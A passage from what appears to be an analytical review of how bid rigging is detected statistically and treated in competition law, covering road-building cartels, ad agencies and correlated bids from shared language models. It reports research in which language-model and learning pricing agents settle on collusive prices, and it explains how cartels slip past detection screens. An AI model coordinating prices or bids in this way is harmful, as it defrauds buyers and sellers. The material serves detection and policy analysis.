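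The winning bid is also isolated, at 4 to 6 below the next bid, while the losing bids are only 1 or 2 apart. If all three bids came from the same symmetrical distribution, the gap between the winning and middle bids would be the larger of the two half the time, and would be larger in all five auctions once in 32 times. Each winner could have asked for 3 more and still won, which would have added 15 to contracts worth 452 in total.

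If firms bid independently, the two patterns would occur together once in 1,296 times, so seeing both is strong evidence against three firms that an investigator already suspects. But an agency that checked 10,000 honest groups of three would flag about eight of them.

Honest firms may also take turns winning because their crews are busy after a win. This explains the isolated bids only if the firm with free crews doesn't know that its rivals are busy. If it knew, it would have bid about 95.

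### Losing bids that ignore costs

A cover bid only has to lose, so it need not reflect the bidder's costs. Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, used this fact to study a ring in state highway construction. Several members bid on most jobs, one seriously and the others with phony higher bids. The ring did not rotate, so a rotation test could easily have missed it.

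Porter and Zona made two estimates of how cost measures affect a firm's rank among the bidders, one from who bid lowest and the other from the ranking of all the bids. If bidding is honest, the two estimates should agree. The ranking of bids from firms outside the ring followed costs, but the ranking of the ring's higher bids did not. Porter and Zona could compare the ring with honest outsiders, but an investigator could not do this if every firm had joined the ring.

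Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, turned this idea into two general tests. The first is conditional independence, which holds that the unexplained parts of two firms' bids should be uncorrelated once the analyst accounts for what everyone knows about costs. The second is exchangeability, which holds that a firm's bidding should depend only on costs, not on who its rivals are. A firm fails the second test if it bids aggressively against one nearby rival but not against another that is equally close and equally busy.

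Bajari and Ye applied the tests to seal coating, a form of road maintenance, in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. In 138 auctions they could compare bids with an engineer's cost estimate. They adjusted for each firm's distance from the site, workload and experience in the state, and for its rivals' distance and spare capacity. Of the 23 pairs of firms that had met at least four times, four failed the independence test and one failed the exchangeability test. Chance alone would produce about one failure per test.

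Bajari and Ye set aside three of these pairs because they seldom bid against each other. The other two pairs both included the market's largest firm, whose owner had received a prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s. In one of them, the unexplained parts of the two firms' bids had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 auctions, far too strong to be chance. A negative correlation fits cover bidding, in which one firm bids high when the other bids low.

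Even so, Bajari and Ye concluded that the firms were probably competing, which would make the two suspicious pairs false positives. They asked two industry veterans what profit margins were realistic, and collusion by either pair would have implied much higher ones. Their conclusion relies heavily on the opinions of these two people, who ran seal-coating businesses themselves.

An earlier version of the analysis produced many more failures. When Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, the contractors pointed out that the analysis ignored familiarity with each state's regulations. Bajari and Ye then added the experience variable above to measure that familiarity. An analyst who doesn't know the trade can easily mistake the effect of an omitted cost for collusion.

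The tests can also miss a real cartel. If every firm submits 1.1 times its competitive bid, the bids are still independent and follow costs, so they pass both tests. In 2003 Bajari and Ye knew of no documented cartel that had deliberately passed them.

### A cartel that looked competitive

The Ticino road builders' written agreement required each bidder to calculate its bid in full, avoid identical cover bids, and base cover bids on costs it could justify item by item. Firms with higher costs therefore tended to submit higher cover bids, as they would in honest competition.

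Imhof and colleagues applied both of Bajari and Ye's tests to 103 pairs of firms, all of them in the cartel. The independence test missed 86 pairs and the exchangeability test missed 69, so together they flagged at most 51.

In these data, the exchangeability test flagged competing firms at a higher rate than colluding ones. After the cartel collapsed in 2005, it flagged 14 of the 26 pairs it could examine (54 per cent), compared with 33 per cent while the cartel was running. The later period had only 40 tenders, so this false-alarm rate is very rough.

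A comparison with official cost estimates would not have exposed the cartel either. Engineers had probably based their estimates on past bids, which the cartel had inflated. During the cartel, the lowest bids were close to the estimates or above them. After it collapsed, they fell to about 30 percentage points below the estimates.

Imhof and colleagues argue that simpler screens, which measure how the bids in a tender are spread out, would probably have caught the cartel. Designated losers have to bid safely above the designated winner, even when their bids follow costs, which can distort the gaps between bids. Passing the cost-based tests is weak evidence that firms are competing.

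### Winners that could have asked for more

Chassang and colleagues looked for such distortions in Japanese public works, using about 7,100 municipal auctions from 2004 to 2018 and about 78,000 national ones from 2001 to 2006. They measured the gap between each bid and the best rival bid as a share of the reserve price, the most the buyer would pay. In both sets of auctions, surprisingly few bids lost by a very small margin.

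If hardly anyone loses narrowly, winners could have asked for slightly more at little risk. Suppose a firm with cost c bids b and wins a share D of its auctions. If it raised its bids by a fraction x, it would win a smaller share D′. A competing firm must not gain from this, so

(b(1 + x) − c)D′ ≤ (b − c)D.

This condition is easiest to meet when the cost is zero, where it becomes D′/D ≤ 1/(1 + x). A competing firm that raised its bids by 1 per cent would therefore have to lose at least about 1 per cent of its wins, whatever its costs, and at least 9 per cent if costs made up 90 per cent of its bid. In parts of the Japanese data, firms would have lost almost no wins by raising their bids slightly. The investigator can run this test without knowing the firms' costs or what they knew about each other.

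Chassang and colleagues also tested small cuts in bids. A cut of 2 per cent would have increased wins by 349 per cent in the municipal auctions and 307 per cent in the national ones. In the municipal case, a competing firm would pass up that gain only if its profit margin was below about 2.6 per cent of its bid. But with a margin that thin, asking for 1 per cent more would raise its profit on each contract by more than a third, which makes its failure to bid higher harder to explain. This is partly why Chassang and colleagues found the tests of lower and higher bids more informative together than separately.

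The shortage of close losing bids fits other signs of collusion. It was much weaker among bids below 80 per cent of the reserve price than among bids above 90 per cent. Japan's competition authority had also accused four groups of firms in the national data of bid rigging. In three of these groups, the makers of traffic signs, bridges and floodgates, the shortage disappeared after the investigation began. It persisted among suppliers of prestressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time. Rounding of bids does not explain the result, because Chassang and colleagues found no similar gap when they removed the winning bid from each auction and repeated the analysis on the losing bids.

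Failing the test does not prove collusion, because the test's assumptions may be wrong. For example, it assumes that winning a contract today does not change a firm's costs tomorrow, which may not hold for a builder with limited crews.

An isolated winning bid is the opposite of the close pair of bids that Marshall and Marx suggested looking for. They predicted close bids for a ring that cannot control its members' bids in a single auction. Firms that meet repeatedly can discipline each other in other ways, and a wide gap between the winning bid and the cover bids keeps a small mistake in a cover bid from giving the contract to the wrong firm. An investigator therefore needs some idea of how a suspected cartel enforces its agreement before deciding which gaps look suspicious.

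The evidence of collusion comes from a shortage of narrowly losing bids over many auctions. A wide gap between the two lowest bids in a single auction is not suspicious in itself. In the seal-coating market, which Bajari and Ye judged competitive, the second-lowest bid was on average 8 per cent above the lowest.

### When the auction runs again

In the Japanese national auctions, the reserve price was secret, and if every bid was above it, the ministry announced the lowest bid and asked for new ones. About a quarter of the auctions had at least one rerun. In a 2018 paper that Chassang and colleagues cite, Kawai and Nakabayashi used the relationship between bids in successive rounds to look for collusion.

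One screen checks whether the same firm stays lowest when an auction goes to another round. Suppose firm A bids 100.0 and firm B bids 100.1, and both are above the reserve, so they must bid again. If the firms are competing, each has a roughly even chance of being lowest in the next round. If anything, B has the advantage, since it knows A's bid but A does not know B's. If a cartel has chosen A to win, B will stay above A in every round. If the first-round leader stayed lowest after each of ten such near-ties, chance would be a poor explanation, because at even odds that happens once in 1,024 times.

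The investigator has to focus on near-ties because a firm with much lower costs would stay lowest in every round even without collusion. Near-ties can also help with the problem of busy crews in the example above. Among competing firms, narrow winners should have about as much work in hand as narrow losers. If the winners consistently have less, a cartel may be giving contracts to whichever member is short of work.

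### The spread of bids and machine learning

Other screens reduce each tender to a few statistics. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of railway construction tenders, uses measures such as the average bid, the spread of all the bids and the spread of the losing bids. When firms base their cover bids on the winner's bid instead of their own varied costs, the bids tend to be unusually close together.

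Bids from honest firms can hide the low variation in a cartel's bids. Suppose three cartel members bid 100, 104 and 105. The standard deviation of their bids is 2.6 per cent of the average. If an honest firm bids 85, the figure for the whole tender rises to 9.4 per cent, and the tender looks competitive. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) addresses this problem by calculating the statistics for subgroups of bids within a tender. In this example, one of the four groups of three gives the original 2.6 per cent. But a tender with ten bids has 120 groups of three, and the bids in some of those groups will be close together by chance.

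Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, calculated such statistics for groups of firms in Swiss, Japanese and Italian procurement. They then trained machine-learning programs on known cases to use these statistics to distinguish cartels from competitors. The programs classified 90 per cent of the groups correctly. The most useful statistics in all three countries measured how spread out the bids were and how evenly they were spaced.

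That success rate combines false alarms with missed cartels, and its practical value depends on how common cartels are. Suppose the programs correctly classify 90 per cent of cartels and 90 per cent of honest groups, and an agency checks 1,000 groups, of which 50 are cartels. It will flag 45 of the cartels and 95 of the 950 honest groups. Only about a third of the flagged groups are cartels, which may be good enough for choosing whom to investigate but is far too low for a finding of guilt. The programs may also do worse in a new industry, where cartels may not behave like those in the training data.

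### Firms that keep losing to the same rival

Many public records omit the losing bids. Villamil and Kertész therefore designed a screen that needs only the names of the bidders and the winner. They look for pairs in which one firm wins unusually often when the other also bids. Under their benchmark, every bidder in a tender is equally likely to win, so a firm facing 14 rivals should win one time in 15. The chance of that firm winning three such tenders out of three is 1 in 3,375.

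The screen covered 200,065 contracts that district offices of the Philippine public works department awarded between 2017 and 2025. After a correction for the large number of tests, it flagged 8,728 of 245,368 possible winner-loser combinations. In 84 per cent of these, the loser never beat the winner. In one office, two firms entered the same 171 tenders, and one won 164 of them while the other won none.

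Villamil and Kertész then linked the flagged pairs into networks. In the simplest networks, most regular losers lost to only one winner, as if each designated winner had its own supporters. In the most interconnected networks, a regular loser typically lost to three or four winners, and 70 per cent of the firms that appeared only as losers had never won a contested tender in that office and period. A former official testified that losing contractors received money known as *sahod*, or salary, but that some bidders were legitimate.

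As a check, Villamil and Kertész looked at ten offices that had featured in official referrals or criminal charges. All ten had flagged pairs in the most recent period, but this is weak confirmation because about three quarters of all offices did too. The share of tenders involving a flagged pair is more informative. Of the three offices referred specifically for bid rigging, two had shares of 57 and 58 per cent, among the twelve highest in the country. The third had 27 per cent, almost the same as the 26 per cent average for offices that had flagged pairs but no such referrals or charges.

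The equal-chance benchmark is also the screen's main weakness, because it ignores differences in cost and ability that can lead one firm to beat its rivals repeatedly without colluding. In another office, two firms met in 145 tenders and won 67 and 64 of them, and the screen flagged each as a regular loser to the other. They may have been sharing the work, or they may have been the two strongest firms in a weak field. Villamil and Kertész defend the simple benchmark by arguing that estimates of firms' strength from past wins could themselves reflect collusion.

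The screen can also miss rotation. In the five-contract example, firm A beat firm B twice. With three equal bidders, a firm would win at least two of five contracts by chance 54 per cent of the time. The screen also cannot detect firms that agree not to bid. In the Philippine data, single-bidder tenders were about twice as common in markets without flagged pairs as in markets with them.

### Screening software bidders

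Software bidders could make some of this screening easier. Their logs may record each bidder's valuation of an item, so an investigator would not have to estimate costs from distance and workload, as with road builders. They also take part in far more auctions than road builders do, and a pattern that could plausibly persist by chance for five auctions almost certainly could not for 50,000.

However, more data does not correct a wrong assumption about honest bidding. For example, budget pacing lowers a bidder's next bid after a win, which gives its rivals a better chance. Over thousands of auctions, this could produce a clear pattern of alternating wins without any collusion. Budget pacing also violates the assumption in Chassang and colleagues' test that winning today doesn't affect tomorrow's costs.

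Tests of these screens on software known to have colluded are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who applied a version of the independence test to 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days in automated auctions on the Ethereum network. For each pair of bidders, they correlated the parts of the bids that public information did not explain.

If the bidders were independent, the correlations should approach zero as the amount of data grew. Xu and colleagues tested this on 55 pairs of bidders that had met in at least 3,000 auctions, varying how many of those auctions they used. With thirty times as much data, the 95th percentile of the correlations expected by chance fell from 0.15 to 0.03, while that of the observed correlations fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

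Part of the reason is that one operator can lawfully bid under several names. Five pairs of names, each pair belonging to one operator, had correlations as high as 0.99 and rarely outbid each other, so a collusion screen would flag them first. After Xu and colleagues removed pairs with a known common operator, a screen still needed a correlation threshold of 0.81 to flag no more than 5 per cent of the rest. Also removing pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same time lowered the threshold to 0.50. Both thresholds depend on the assumption that the remaining pairs are honest, which nobody has established.

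A pair of bidders with a known common operator had a higher correlation than another pair about 95 per cent of the time. This validates the screen for detecting operators who bid under several names, but not for detecting collusion between separate bidders.

Even a reliable screen could not distinguish an agreement from learned behaviour. In the earlier example, two Q-learning bidders both bid 0.30 for an item worth 1. Because the bids are equal, there is no isolated winner. But either bidder could raise its bid to 0.35 and win every auction instead of half of them. A competing bidder would pass up that opportunity only if the item were worth no more than 0.40 to it. If the investigator knew the true value, a test like Chassang and colleagues' would rightly reject competition. It would give the same result if the owners had agreed by email to bid 0.30.

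## Competing bidders that use the same model or agent

Competing bidders can coordinate without contacting each other if the same agent bids for both of them. Advertising agencies have bid for competing advertisers since at least 2011, when advertisers began handing over more of their online bidding to specialists. Firms that only share a language model are less closely linked. Each may run the model with its own instructions, so nobody is maximising their joint profit, but the two deployments may still respond similarly to the same item.

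### One agency with several clients

Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, worked out how an agency bids for competing advertisers when it maximises their total profit. The auctions they studied are not first-price. Search engines sell several advertising slots at once, mostly through the generalized second-price auction. Higher bidders get better slots, and the price an advertiser pays per click is the bid just below its own.

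In their example, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the four slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. Under competition the four lower bids are 3.15, 2.3, 1.6 and 1, so the search engine earns

20 × 3.15 + 10 × 2.3 + 5 × 1.6 + 2 × 1 = 96.

Now suppose one agency represents the advertisers with values of 5 and 3. It cuts the bid of the client with a value of 3 from 2.3 to 1.8, which lowers the price the independent advertiser pays for the second slot. That advertiser now has less reason to compete for the top slot. It bids the amount that would leave it equally well off in either slot, so its bid drops from 3.15 to 2.9, since 10(4 − 1.8) = 20(4 − 2.9).

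The search engine's revenue falls to 86. Half of the loss goes to the independent advertiser, which pays 5 less for its clicks. The other half goes to the agency's top client, entirely because of how a rival outside any agreement reacted.

An honest advertiser with a value of 2 would also bid 1.8, so an outsider who sees only this auction can't tell that anything is wrong. If the agency doesn't mind looking suspicious, it bids 1.6 instead and revenue falls to 82.

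Dividing the clients among rival agencies only partly helps. If one agency represents everyone except the advertiser with a value of 3, revenue is 60. If one agency represents the top two of these clients and another represents the bottom two, revenue recovers to 88. Other divisions have no stable set of bids, and Decarolis and colleagues expect bids to cycle, as they did in the early days of this market, when search engines used first-price rules.

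The same incentive exists in a first-price auction for a single item. Suppose three advertisers are known to value an impression at 4, 3 and 1. If they compete, the winner has to bid about 3. An agency that represents the first two can withhold the second advertiser's bid and win for the first with a bid just above 1.

When one agency places the bids of two competing clients, the client that stands aside can't outbid the other unless it leaves the agency. Marshall and Marx found that a ring with this kind of control over its members' bids could suppress all competition among them in both first-price and second-price auctions.

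An agency is unlikely to have trouble calculating which bids to place for its clients. *The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions* (Romano, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2022) turns the agency's choice of bids in search auctions into a shortest-path problem, which computers solve quickly.

### What shared agencies cost search engines

In *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023) looked for coordination between advertisers that shared an agency, using a large search engine's internal records from 2010 and 2011. They studied 71 popular keywords, on each of which one agency bid for exactly two advertisers. By following each keyword over many auctions, they could detect coordination that looks competitive in any single auction.

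Coordinated bidding by the agency was detected for 55 per cent of the keywords. It cost the search engine at most 5.3 to 10.4 per cent of the revenue it would have earned under competitive bidding, and about three quarters of the loss came from independent advertisers lowering their own bids. The loss estimates are upper limits because only a range for what the agency's clients were willing to pay can be inferred from coordinated bids.

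*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) analyses nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. Seven networks owned most of the large US ad agencies and bid for their clients through central trading desks. When a network buys an agency, clients that used to have separate bidders now share one. Such deals raised concentration by an average of 245 points on the Herfindahl index (0.0245 on the 0-to-1 scale), and an increase of that size lowered Google's revenue in the affected market by an estimated 11.3 per cent.

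That estimate covers other practices as well as coordinated bids. A network can also split keywords between its clients, or alternate the clients by postcode and quarter of an hour so that they never bid in the same auction. It is a short-run estimate, and Google has since changed its reserve prices and cut the number of slots, perhaps in response. Decarolis and Rovigatti consider these practices generally lawful when the agency decides on them by itself.

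Both studies concern search advertising, and comparable estimates for first-price display auctions are hard to find.

### Bids that rise and fall together

When two firms separately use the same language model, no agency is maximising their joint profit. Xu and colleagues showed that the seller can still lose money if the model makes the firms' bids rise and fall together.

In the earlier example of two bids that are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the winning bid averages 2/3 if the bids are independent and 1/2 if they are identical. This is because the higher bid equals the average of the two bids plus half the gap between them, and identical bids have no gap. Identical bids therefore reduce the seller's average revenue by a quarter, even though each bidder's bids have the same distribution in both cases.

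A pairwise test can detect correlated bids between firms that use the same model by checking whether both firms bid unusually high or low in the same auctions. A test on one bidder's record can't detect the correlation, however many auctions it covers, because each record looks normal on its own. In simulated markets with eight bidders, such a pairwise test had a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of about 3.1/√N after N auctions, which is 0.16 after 400 auctions and 0.03 after 10,000.

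A test of one bidder's bids works if the shared influence lasts from one auction to the next, because the bidder's consecutive bids then resemble each other more than they would without that influence.

Correlation between bids can reduce both the seller's revenue and the bidders' profit. Suppose two bidders value the item at 1 and bid uniformly between 0 and 1, while a third always bids 0.90. If the two bid independently, at least one of them beats 0.90 in 19 per cent of auctions. If their bids are identical, they beat it in only 10 per cent. The seller's revenue falls from 0.910 to 0.905, and the pair's profit from 0.0093 to 0.0050. However, correlation raised the pair's profit in all the markets Xu and colleagues simulated in which every bidder's bids varied unpredictably.

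### Twenty models in a first-price auction

Xu and colleagues tested whether shared models produce correlated bids by having 20 language models from 19 developers bid in a first-price auction for simulated orders. Each model ran under three different prompts, making 60 agents, and each agent bid in 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The researchers predicted each bid from six known features of the order, such as its size and the number of competitors, and then correlated the parts of the bids that these features didn't predict.

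| Temperature | Same model, different prompts | 95% interval | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 | −0.001 |

At a temperature of 0.3, two deployments of one model were slightly but clearly correlated, while different models were not. The correlation fell as temperature rose, and this trend is unlikely to be chance. But 0.3 was the only setting at which the interval excluded zero, and the correlation was gone at 1.0. Lee notes that 1.0 was the default for all four providers in his pricing experiment, and that GPT-5 models accept no other value. Firms that keep the default may therefore see little correlation, at least with models like these, many of which were small or already old.

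The effect is also small. If the two uniform bidders above had a correlation of 0.053, the average winning bid would fall from 0.667 to about 0.662. Xu and colleagues treat the experiment as evidence that the mechanism exists and don't use it to estimate revenue losses.

One suggestion is that regulators could require higher temperatures. Randomness breaks the link between two deployments, but it also makes each one's bids less accurate. The spread of bids rose from 10.1 to 18.1 as temperature went up. A firm would have to accept that noise even though it may not have the problem the rule is meant to fix.

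The size of the correlation also depends on what the investigator adjusts for. Adjusting for only two of the six order features doubled the same-model figure at 0.3, to 0.110. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models are judged to agree too much depends on the baseline and on which models and questions are compared.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Xu and colleagues suggest that forecasting differs from bidding because competent forecasters all approach the same right answer, whereas bidding has no such answer. But much of the correlation in forecasting could arise because the models' answers were compared with the same outcomes. Two independent forecasters who both answered 70 per cent to every question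 would have perfectly correlated errors, since the same outcomes would surprise them both.

Bids from the same model could be more correlated when bidders gain from matching each other. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested pairs of language models first with no reward for agreeing, then in games that rewarded either matching or different answers. Pairs that agreed more often without a reward also agreed more often in both kinds of game. Two deployments of one model might therefore settle easily on the same low bid but have more difficulty taking turns winning, because taking turns requires them to bid differently.

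### When honest rivals are already correlated

A pairwise test is useful only if honest bidders bid almost independently. In the Ethereum block-building auctions, even honest bidders' bids were correlated, so the screen described earlier needed a correlation threshold of 0.50 to 0.81. These bidders probably respond to the same valuable transactions, and some share infrastructure.

A cartel could hide below such a threshold. Xu and colleagues calculated that five bidders with a correlation of 0.50 would reduce the sellers' revenue by 4.6 per cent, and two would reduce it by 0.46 per cent. Two deployments of one language model, with a correlation of 0.053, would be far below the threshold.

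However, the revenue figures are based on an assumed correlation almost ten times as high as the one in the language-model experiment. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the Ethereum bidders do not run language models and that they connect the two halves of their work only by argument. The Ethereum data show how badly a correlation screen can fail in a real market, but not that shared models cause correlated bids there.

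### Whether mixing models helps

If shared models are a risk, an obvious remedy is for competitors to use different ones. The evidence for this is mixed and comes from pricing, where coordination usually means a shared high price. Lee's four-seller experiment also included markets that mixed small models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. The table compares the profit index in each mixed market with the average for the same models in single-model markets.

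| Models in the market | Mixed market | Average of same-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Over all runs, mixed markets averaged 0.31 and same-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and Claude at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models mostly stopped reacting. Markets with Gemini started higher and tended to settle higher.

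Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than its same-model counterparts, and that result holds in only one of Lee's two tests after correction for the number of comparisons. The difference may also be due more to the GPT model than to diversity. That model kept changing its prices, and markets that included it settled in only 11 of 100 runs. The three mixtures without it averaged 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the other three models in same-model markets. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

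Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that differences in patience, access to data and type of algorithm lowered prices more than a difference in model size did. Two patient sellers running the same DeepSeek model charged 22 per cent above the competitive price. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one seller cared only about the short run, and to 7 per cent when one saw less of its competitor's price history. Against a Q-learning seller it was 2 or 8 per cent, depending on whether that seller was still learning. Pairing a large version of the model with a smaller one only lowered the markup to 21 per cent, because the smaller version followed the larger one's lead.

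A different kind of algorithm, goal or information seems to disrupt coordination more reliably than a different brand of language model. This agrees with the auction simulations in which Q-learning bidders became competitive when facing most other types of algorithm.

In Lee's study, DeepSeek sellers settled on prices about six cents below those of Gemini sellers and earned more, but the Gemini sellers still made sales and rarely responded. This pattern would be harder to sustain in a first-price auction for a single item, because a bidder that is always slightly outbid wins nothing and so has a much stronger reason to react.

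### Counting decision-makers

Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to prove coordination from bids. For one day of Ethereum data, they calculated the Herfindahl concentration index from how often each bidder held the highest bid. Grouping the bidding identities by operator raised the index from 0.066, equivalent to a market with 15 equal bidders, to 0.228, equivalent to about four. Also grouping identities whose bids moved together raised it to 0.278.

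The best argument for counting agency networks rather than advertisers comes from acquisitions of advertising agencies. When a network bought an agency, Google's revenue fell. The deal changed the count of networks but didn't have to change the number of advertisers, so a regulator who counted only advertisers could miss it. Counting networks also doesn't require the regulator to show that anyone intended to coordinate.

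It is difficult to count how many separate operators are bidding. *Maximizing revenue in the presence of intermediaries* (2021) points out that sellers usually can't tell which buyers an intermediary represents. In the Ethereum data, the operator labels covered only 24 of 48 bidders. Grouping bidders by bid patterns alone was unreliable. At one setting, it split a single operator's five identities and merged two operators that had separate labels. Regulators could require bidders to disclose who bids for them, which would be simpler than inferring it.

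It is less clear how to count firms that share only a language model. Suppose ten equal bidders use three models, with four on one and three on each of the others. The Herfindahl index is 0.10 if we count firms and 0.34 if we count models. With correlations as low as those in the 20-model experiment, 0.10 is much closer to the truth. A shared agency that sees and sets both clients' bids should count as one decision-maker, but firms that share only a model should be counted separately unless their bids turn out to move together far more than they did in that experiment.

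A high count of shared bidders doesn't prove harm either. Decarolis and Rovigatti found that advertisers nearly doubled the number of keywords they bid on after joining an agency, from about 250 to almost 500, which brings more bidders into some auctions. The count is therefore more useful for reviewing agency mergers, or for deciding where a seller needs a higher reserve price, than for punishing the firms involved.

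## What competition law can reach

Competition law distinguishes sharply between a cartel, an agency that bids for two rivals, and a pair of Q-learning bidders that stopped exploring too soon, even when the seller loses the same amount in each case. In a US bid-rigging case, a court first has to decide whether the bidders had an agreement. If they did not, the size of the seller's loss makes no difference.

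### Agreements and parallel bids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a US appeals court, explained how judges apply it. There must be some form of agreement, which earlier rulings describe as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and it must restrain trade unreasonably. Judges usually decide whether a restraint is unreasonable by weighing its harms against its benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means the defendants cannot argue that theirs did no harm.

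Bid rigging can be a crime. In August 2026 a jury in Oklahoma City convicted an erosion-control company, its vice president and an estimator of rigging bids for public construction work, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). They and their competitors had divided contracts by region, submitted deliberately high bids and declined to bid, which are three of the four bid-rigging schemes the OECD lists. The vice president and the estimator each face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the company faces a fine of up to $100 million.

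Similar bids alone don't prove an agreement, because competitors may arrive at them independently. A plaintiff without direct evidence must therefore point to what lawyers call plus factors. The Third Circuit names three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as firms exchanging assurances. The screen that Chassang and colleagues ran on Japanese tenders produces evidence of conduct against a firm's own interest, since it finds bidders that passed up profitable bids.

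In a market with few firms, however, judges give less weight to evidence that a firm had a motive to collude or acted against its own interest. Each firm may avoid cutting its price simply because it expects its rivals to notice and match the cut. Economists who test for collusion look for this fear of retaliation, but a US judge can accept it as an innocent explanation for high prices, or for low bids.

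European law is somewhat broader because Article 101 of the EU treaty and the UK's Competition Act 1998 cover "concerted practices" as well as agreements. They can therefore apply to firms that knowingly coordinate without agreeing on a plan. Both still allow a firm to adapt independently to what it sees its rivals do.

### People agree and software carries it out

Under competition law, it makes little difference whether software was used if people made the agreement. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's blog post *AI and collusion* (2026) describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to keep to the deal. In the United States, David Topkins, who also sold posters online, pleaded guilty to price fixing in 2015. Because his case ended in a plea deal, it did not test how criminal law applies to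 pricing algorithms, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *U.S. DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered algorithmic pricing tools*.

The same reasoning covers two contractors whose managers agree to take turns and then program their bidding software accordingly. They break the law when they agree, even if one later cheats. The Third Circuit quotes an old Supreme Court rule that "prices are fixed when they are agreed upon", whether or not the conspirators always stick to them. In the Amsterdam experiment, 34 per cent of designated losers bid anyway, but real firms would have been guilty in every auction in which they made an agreement. A cartel can therefore be illegal even if its revenue index is close to zero, while algorithms that learn to reach an index of 0.79 without communicating may be lawful.

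### A shared vendor pools the bidders' data

Competitors can also coordinate through a company that sells software to all of them. Lawyers picture this as a wheel in which the vendor is the hub, its customers are the spokes, and an agreement among the customers is the rim. Without that agreement, there are only separate contracts with a supplier, which judges assess under the more lenient rule of reason.

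Two lawsuits over the same hotel software show what can establish the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. Hotel guests sued casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, along with the software vendor, Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the Las Vegas guests in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026. A lower court had also dismissed the Atlantic City case, but the Third Circuit revived it on 29 July 2026.

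The Atlantic City guests say that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its current prices and occupancy, which are not public. The software allegedly combined this data with competing hotels' data to recommend room rates, and the hotels accepted its recommendations 90 per cent of the time. Staff needed special permission to override a rate, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did so.

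The guests also allege that in 2022 the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 per cent more for them. This looks odd for casinos, which have a reason to fill rooms cheaply because guests gamble. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion for the hotels' confidence that rivals would not cut rates. US consumer prices rose by about 14 per cent over the same period, which weakens the price figures as evidence on their own. The judges had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, but the guests still have to prove them.

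Lawyers disagree about whether the Third and Ninth Circuits are in conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a possible conflict the Supreme Court might have to settle. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the cases differed more in their allegations than in the law the courts applied. On appeal, the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other, and they never alleged that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Arnold & Porter's reading is more convincing, because the Ninth Circuit wrote that such sharing might have changed its analysis. Holland & Knight (2026) also sees a consensus emerging, in which claims about pooled confidential data can go forward and other claims against users of common software fail.

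Courts have not settled how strictly to treat algorithmic price fixing. In December 2024 a court in Seattle refused to dismiss a case against the software company Yardi and held that such price fixing could be illegal per se. A&O Shearman notes that other courts have preferred the rule of reason because these arrangements involve a supplier as well as competitors.

The Third Circuit borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. If a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do it either. Bob plays the same role as the coordinator in Aoyagi's scheme, who takes reports of both bidders' values and then tells them who should win. A vendor that did this for competing bidders would face serious legal risk if the bidders knew how it worked.

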